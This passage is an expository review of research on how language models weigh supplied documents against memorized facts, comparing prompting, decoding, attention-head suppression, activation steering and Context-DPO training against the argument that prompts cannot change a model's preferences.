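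Prompting looked far more effective on a simpler set of one-sentence facts, where the best prompt raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 followed conflicting statements from 25.7 to 95.6 percent. But the default prompt for these questions contained only the fact and a sentence to complete, with no instructions. On Natural Questions, where the default prompt already had instructions and worked examples, the selected prompt lowered GPT-4.1's rate from 54.2 to 49.2 percent.

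Training and one way of suppressing attention heads also did much better on the one-sentence facts than elsewhere. Hagström and colleagues therefore ask whether some techniques help only when the original prompt is poor. This is a serious possibility for all the methods in this section. The comparison by Lee and colleagues is valuable because their decoding method still helped after they made the instruction strict.

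When asked to check whether a document was relevant, models often judged it irrelevant because it stated a wrong fact, even when they were told to ignore their own knowledge. Qwen2.5 7B judged only 10.7 percent of the conflicting one-sentence documents relevant, compared with 82.1 percent for GPT-4.1. Anyone who uses such a check should tell the model that a document can be both relevant and wrong, and test whether the model makes this distinction.

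### What each route requires

| Route | Access to the model | Preparation | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | Text in and out | Write and test the wording | Almost none |
| Checking and revising | Text in and out | Write several prompts | Several requests per answer |
| Context-aware decoding | Scores for all possible next words | Choose α | About twice the computation |
| Lee and colleagues' decoding | Scores for all possible next words | Choose two strengths | 3.1 times the generation time |
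| Suppressing attention heads | The model's inner workings | Find the right heads | Low |
| Context-DPO, CANOE or Knowledgeable-R1 | The ability to retrain | Training data and powerful hardware | Almost none |

People who use a commercial model through a chat window can use only the methods in the first two rows. Hagström and colleagues reached three of their models, including GPT-4.1, through the companies' online services, and tested only prompting and checking on those. The decoding and training results therefore come almost entirely from open models. Most of these are small, and they often follow instructions less well.

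A company that runs its own open model can also change its decoding or training. If it answers many similar questions from documents it trusts, training may be worth the initial cost because it doesn't make each answer more expensive. A change to decoding is easier to try and to switch off, but it slows every answer. Either change can give errors in the documents more influence over the answers, and Lee and colleagues advise users of their method to first check any text retrieved from sources the users don't control.

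## Does a prompt leave the model's preferences unchanged?

Some researchers think prompting is the wrong kind of remedy, even when it scores well. Bi and colleagues, for example, describe prompts and changes to decoding as external methods that "fail to fundamentally improve" a model's faithfulness, because they change nothing inside the model. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), which proposes another form of training, argues that methods such as putting examples in the prompt "can hardly replace the model's inherent knowledge".

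Neither paper sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. A prompt changes none of the model's weights (another word for its parameters).
2. The model's preference for its parametric knowledge therefore remains.
3. That preference helps to decide the answer whenever the document and the model's memory conflict.
4. Prompting therefore can't make a model follow documents reliably, and training is needed.

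A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but that is little evidence that the model has lasting preferences that make it unreliable at following a supplied document. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible prompt, including prompts that tell it to follow a document. The same weights can translate one user's letter into French and another's into Japanese, and nobody infers that the model has a lasting preference for French that makes its Japanese unreliable.

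The line between external and internal methods is also hard to draw. Bi and colleagues treat their training method, Context-DPO, as internal because it changes the weights. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* lists it as external because it trains the model without examining how the model represents a conflict. Since papers apply these labels differently, a user can't rely on them to predict which method will work.

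### Three meanings of "preference"

"Preference" could refer to three different probabilities here, and its meaning shifts during the argument. The first is p(y | q), the probability that a model gives the answer y to a question q. The second is p(y | d, q), where the prompt also contains a document d. The third is p(y | i, d, q), where an instruction i is added as well.

The closed-book answer, which comes from p(y | q), is Jack Dorsey in the Twitter example. The default weighing, p(y | d, q), is how the model balances its memory against the passage about Musk when the prompt doesn't specify which source to use. People usually mean this default weighing when they call a model stubborn. The instructed weighing, p(y | i, d, q), is how the model balances the two sources when the user instructs it to answer only from the passage.

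| | What a prompt does | What training can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answer | Leaves it in place | Change it, though Context-DPO seems mostly not to |
| Default weighing | Leaves it in place | Change it, which is the main aim of Context-DPO |
| Instructed weighing | Sets it, through the choice of instruction | Change it, along with the response to other prompts |

If the user starts a new conversation without the instruction, the model gives the same probabilities as before. The stored fact survives too. In *FutureBench*, a different instruction restored most of the correct answers that a false passage had displaced. The model therefore keeps its preference, both in its closed-book answers and in how it weighs memory against a document by default. But when the user includes an instruction, the answer comes from the instructed weighing. The argument's conclusion is about that case,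 and the remaining preference doesn't show that memory still counts for much there.

How a model weighs its memory against the prompt by default can also change with the wording of the question. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They kept the false statement and changed only the form of the question, for example to "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This alone shifted the rate at which a model gave the memorized answer by up to 95 percentage points, although none of the wordings specified which source to use.

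Irrelevant text had large effects as well. In Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29 to 93 percent. The same kind of text lowered that share in some newer models, by as much as 28 to 39 points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is "not a stable, model-level property".

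If the balance can shift this much with the wording of a question, the model has no fixed tendency for a prompt to leave unchanged, and whoever writes the prompt is choosing among very different balances. A defender of the argument could reply that an erratic preference is still a preference, and is harder to override because nobody can predict it. That is a fair warning against trusting a single prompt, but it doesn't show that prompts leave the model's preferences unchanged.

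### If the influences add up

The claim that memory always helps to decide the answer suggests a pair of scales, with memory on one side and the document and instruction on the other. A simple model makes this exact. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 when the probability p is 50 percent, positive above that and negative below:

log-odds of following the document = document + instruction − memory

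Suppose that the document contributes 2 and the instruction contributes 2. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the strength of the memory would matter:

| Strength of memory | Document only | Document and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1, or 27% | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, or 73% |
| 6 | 2 − 6 = −4, or 2% | 2 + 2 − 6 = −2, or 12% |

The same instruction gains 46 points against the weaker memory and 10 against the stronger one. This supports the argument that memory influences every answer, and a prompt that does very well on obscure facts fails on well-known ones.

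Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow. An instruction that contributed 7 instead of 2 would raise the rate against the stronger memory to 95 percent. If training made the document count for 2 more, the rate without any instruction would be 12 percent, the same as with the weak instruction. In this model, a contribution of a given size has the same effect whether it comes from the prompt or the weights.

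A sum of this kind fits some real behaviour very well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a narcissist or a psychopath. They put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, all in keeping with that personality, and in some runs also steered the model's activations. Their formula for the log-odds that the model takes on the personality is:

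log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the model's starting tendency, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The constants γ, α and a come from fitting the formula to the data, and α makes each further example count for slightly less. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

Without steering, the personality becomes more likely than not once N passes (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α)). If γ is 2 and α is 0.5 (again, invented numbers), this takes about 2 examples for a starting tendency b of −3, and 9 for one of −6. By 128 examples, the −6 still counts, but it makes no visible difference because the examples contribute more than 22. Bigelow and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. The model changed quite suddenly and was then close to its maximum however they steered it.

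A tendency can therefore persist while the prompt almost completely determines the model's behaviour. The experiments tested personalities and a task with swapped labels, and the researchers chose tasks that they expected a model to pick up from examples. They did not test documents, so separate evidence is needed to show whether the same is true there.

### Where a switch fits better

If the effects of memory and document simply add up, models should follow a document less when it contradicts a famous fact. Jeripity Venkata's tests did not always show this pattern. When models were instructed to use only the document, the 100 percent rate of following it held for both famous and obscure facts. Even with no instruction, a fact's fame made little difference for any model except Llama.

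These results suggest that the model answers from either the document or its memory, rather than combining the two. If so, the strength of the memory has no effect on the answer when the model uses the document.

Rates this close to 100 percent are weak evidence, though, because a sum with one very large term would also produce them. If the instruction in the simple model contributed 10, the document would win 99.99 percent of the time against a memory of strength 3 and 99.8 percent of the time against one of strength 6, and 100 test questions are too few to distinguish either rate from 100 percent.

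Cases where models only partly obeyed the instruction are more informative, and adding the instruction's effect to the model's existing preference fits them better. When told to use its own knowledge, Llama 4 Maverick still followed the document on 55.9 percent of the obscure questions and 27.3 percent of the famous ones. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 76.5 and 39.4 percent. If the effects add, the instruction should lower the log-odds of following the document by the same amount for both kinds of question. Compared with no instruction, it lowered Llama's log-odds by about 2.6 for obscure questions and 1.9 for famous ones, and DeepSeek's by 2.4 and 3.2. Each group had only 33 or 34 questions, so these gaps between obscure and famous questions could easily be chance.

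A sum of separate effects also describes the results when models had already answered from memory in an earlier turn. In that setting, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a subject's page views cut the odds of following the document by roughly 31 to 40 percent, although the evidence was weaker for Gemini than for the other four models.

The same mechanism may not apply to every model and prompt. Commercial models given a clear instruction behave like a switch, while open models that only half obey behave more like a sum. Fame is also an imperfect measure of how firmly a model has stored a fact. Of the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, 17 gave the memorized capital clearly more often for countries that people mention more, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly.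 If so, finding no difference between famous and obscure facts doesn't prove that the strength of the memory is irrelevant.

### Heads for memory and heads for documents

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked inside the model for the competition between the prompt and what the model learned in training. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early open models, prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They disabled parts of each model and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

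In these models, information about the question reaches the last position in the prompt first. In later layers, some attention heads bring in "Paris" from what the model learned in training, and others copy "Rome" from the passage. Jin and colleagues call the first group memory heads and the second context heads. They locate the conflict where the two flows of information merge.

To test this, they disabled either the memory heads or the context heads. Across eight models, disabling memory heads raised the average share of answers based on the passage from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Disabling context heads raised the average share based on memory from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. This is probably the best evidence that memory helps to decide the answer, since both answers are active at once and weakening one strengthens the other.

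Later work found that the same head can act as a context head in one test and a memory head in another. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) ranked the heads of a small Gemma model by their effect when a single sentence gave a false capital, then tested the top four on longer, coherent passages that also gave a false capital. Two of the four had the opposite effect on the longer passages.

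The effects of disabling individual heads were not additive either. Li and colleagues wanted the model to give its memorized answer despite a coherent false passage. Disabling the most useful head raised the probability of that answer from 3 to 12 percent, and disabling the best three raised it to 24 percent, but disabling the best ten raised it to only 14 percent. They think a head's effect depends on its input from earlier layers. Since the prompt shapes that input, no fixed set of memory heads works the same way for every prompt.

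A model's stored knowledge still affects its activations when it reads a document that contradicts that knowledge. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* compared models' activations on statements that agreed with their knowledge and statements that conflicted with it. The activations formed two separable groups, generally more distinct in the later layers, and a small classifier could learn to tell them apart. A model that is following a false passage may therefore still carry a signal that something in the passage is wrong. This supports the claim that the knowledge remains, but it doesn't show that the signal determines the answer.

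### A single direction that selects the source

Jin and colleagues studied which answer a model gives when it isn't told which source to use. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions about which source to use. They gave it false passages with instructions such as "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context". A question counted as correct only if the model gave the passage's answer under one instruction and its own answer under the other. The trained model did this 95 percent of the time.

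They then took pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied intermediate results from one run into the other. Copying the output of the attention heads in layers 12 to 16 was enough to swap the answer, but the passage's answer became probable only after layer 24. The model therefore seems to register which source to use before it retrieves the answer.

The researchers narrowed the switch down to a single direction in layer 16. The activations at a layer are a list of thousands of numbers, which together mark a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space, and one number gives the position along it. They replaced that number and left everything else in the layer alone:

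new activations = h − (u·h)u + c·u

Here h is the original list of activations, u is the direction, and u·h is the position of h along that direction. Setting c to 6 made the model answer from the passage, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. With the instruction deleted and c set by hand, the trained model still answered 83 percent of the questions correctly both from the passage and from memory.

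The direction also worked in a version of Llama that had never had this training. With c set by hand, the standard chat model scored 73 percent, much better than it did with a written instruction. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Versions of Llama that handled the task better also had a wider gap between the two instructions along the direction, with a correlation of 0.908.

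### Is an instruction only on the surface?

This result is evidence that prompting isn't superficial. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it affects more than the last step, where the model picks its words. An instruction changes the model's activations for as long as it is in the prompt, and some of that change is along the direction that selects the source. A researcher with full access to the model can also set the value along that direction by hand. Minder and colleagues suggest that different ways of teaching a model this task all work by teaching it to set this value.

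The direction is probably not the whole mechanism. It works best when the model can copy its answer straight from the passage. The model does less well when it has to use a false statement in a further step, such as working out (5 + 1) / 2 from a passage that states that 5 + 1 = 8.

The direction also works better on some documents than others. Dinh Ho and colleagues applied the published directions and prompts to passages that three models had resisted. The combination worked 96 to 98 percent of the time on written false passages like those used to find the directions, but only 47 to 52 percent of the time on web text with one altered mention. For Llama, adding steering to the prompt raised the success rate on web text only from 46.7 to 47.4 percent, and the best plain instruction did much better. These altered texts often contradict themselves, which may make any method look worse, but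 a direction that worked on every kind of document should still have changed more of the answers.

A single direction can also only represent one source prevailing over the other, so it can't show how much each contributed when the two agree or when each supplies half of the answer. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, point out that this happens often. They fitted two directions instead, one for memory and one for the document, and found that two were enough to separate the contributions in their data.

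They then tracked both contributions through longer explanations. Both sources continued to contribute throughout, with memory making up slightly more of the total on average. Memory accounted for 54 percent of the combined score in responses with unsupported content, compared with 51 percent in the others. In a set of 450 responses, a judging model found unsupported content in 243. Lowering the memory contribution reduced this to 202, raising the document's contribution reduced it to 221, and doing both reduced it to 193.

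This supports the argument better than short questions do. An instruction may get a model to rely entirely on the document for a one-word answer, but the model may still draw on memory in almost every sentence of an explanation.

### From a lasting preference to unreliable answers

Even if memory persists and often influences the answer, whether prompting is reliable depends on how often it fails, which can only be determined by testing. The results are mixed. Instructions worked every time with one-sentence documents, but instructing models to be faithful when summarizing made a few of them worse.

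Added text can make a model follow a passage it had resisted, even when its weights stay fixed. For each such passage, Dinh Ho and colleagues used software to search for 20 tokens to add at the end. These were mostly gibberish and contained no instruction. With the additions, the three models followed written false passages 98 to 100 percent of the time and altered web text 88 to 95 percent of the time.

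The 20 tokens of added text changed how the models used the passage, rather than simply supplying the answer. When the researchers kept this text but blanked out the answer in the passage, the models gave the answer only 12 to 15 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the answer with a different name, the models mostly gave the new name. The models' preference for memory was unchanged but did not prevent this, so the argument's conclusion is false as a claim about what any prompt could do.

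A defender can reasonably reply that nobody could write such a prompt. The search needs full access to the model, and a person limited to ordinary language may find nothing as effective. Even the best plain instruction failed on many of the passages that Mistral had resisted. But a defender who replies this way gives up the original reasoning. The problem is now finding the right words for a particular model, and a lasting preference explains at most part of that difficulty.

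The stronger reply is that a prompt's effect doesn't last or spread. When Dinh Ho and colleagues asked Llama the same question again, it still followed the passage in only 17 percent of the cases where the optimized text had worked at first. Sometimes it corrected itself without being asked and stated the true fact. Instructions also carried over poorly to follow-up questions. They therefore describe their text as steering how the model weighs a document at the moments they optimized it for, "rather than as changing what the model answers in general".

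A different prompt could repair the first problem without changing the weights. When researchers searched for text that would work on both the first question and its repeat, Llama followed the passage in 96 percent of the cases where the earlier text had failed, compared with 15 percent after a search of the same length on the first question alone. So a prompt can cover later turns, but only if someone has anticipated them. The model's default weighing takes over wherever the instruction is missing or no longer has any effect. Training can improve that default for users who forget the instruction or never knew they needed one.

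### What training leaves in place

The conclusion that training is needed holds only if training removes the preference that a prompt leaves in place. Training with Context-DPO barely changed the models' scores on a truthfulness test, so it doesn't seem to remove their stored facts. But the test didn't cover the facts that the training contradicted, so some of those may have been lost.

Training did change how the model weighs a document against its memory by default. Bi and colleagues found that, at the words where the document's answer and the memorized answer diverge, the average score for the document's version was 17 to 21 points higher after training than before. A trained model therefore still has a memory that contradicts the document, but gives it less weight. If a surviving memory were enough to make prompting unreliable, it would make this training unreliable too.

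Changing the weights isn't enough by itself to make a model follow the document either. Bi and colleagues also trained the same models to imitate faithful answers, without stubborn answers for comparison. On single-step questions, this raised the rate of following the document by 0.8 percentage points for Qwen2 7B and 0.1 for Mistral. The "external" method, the prompt with Bob as narrator, raised it far more.

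Context-DPO gave similarly uneven results when other researchers applied it. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports how often two newer models gave exactly the document's answer on the same kind of question:

| | Ordinary prompt | Opinion plus instruction | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0% | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 69.2% | 63.9% |

Training worked better than the prompt on Llama but didn't help Qwen3. Qwen3's scores before and after training are so close on every test that the training may have barely changed the model. The prompt was also unreliable. On *FaithEval*'s passages of invented evidence, it cut Llama's exact-match rate from 53.1 to 15.1 percent, though this measure may have penalized answers that the prompt only caused the model to word differently.

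Training for other purposes can also shift how a model weighs memorized answers against a document by default, in either direction. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after the general training that prepares them for users. This training made memorized answers that contradicted the prompt 12.7 percentage points less common in the Qwen3 family, but 20.9 points more common in the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3. A developer who wants a model to follow documents can't assume that further training will help and has to measure its effect, as with a choice of prompt.

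Prompting and training can also work together. Bi and colleagues also tested models on prompts that contained new facts and worked examples of how to answer from them. With one example, Mistral got 53.6 percent of the questions right before Context-DPO training and 74.2 percent after it. With five examples, it got 58.4 percent before and 82.3 percent after. Training helped more than the extra examples did, but the trained model still gained about eight points from those examples.
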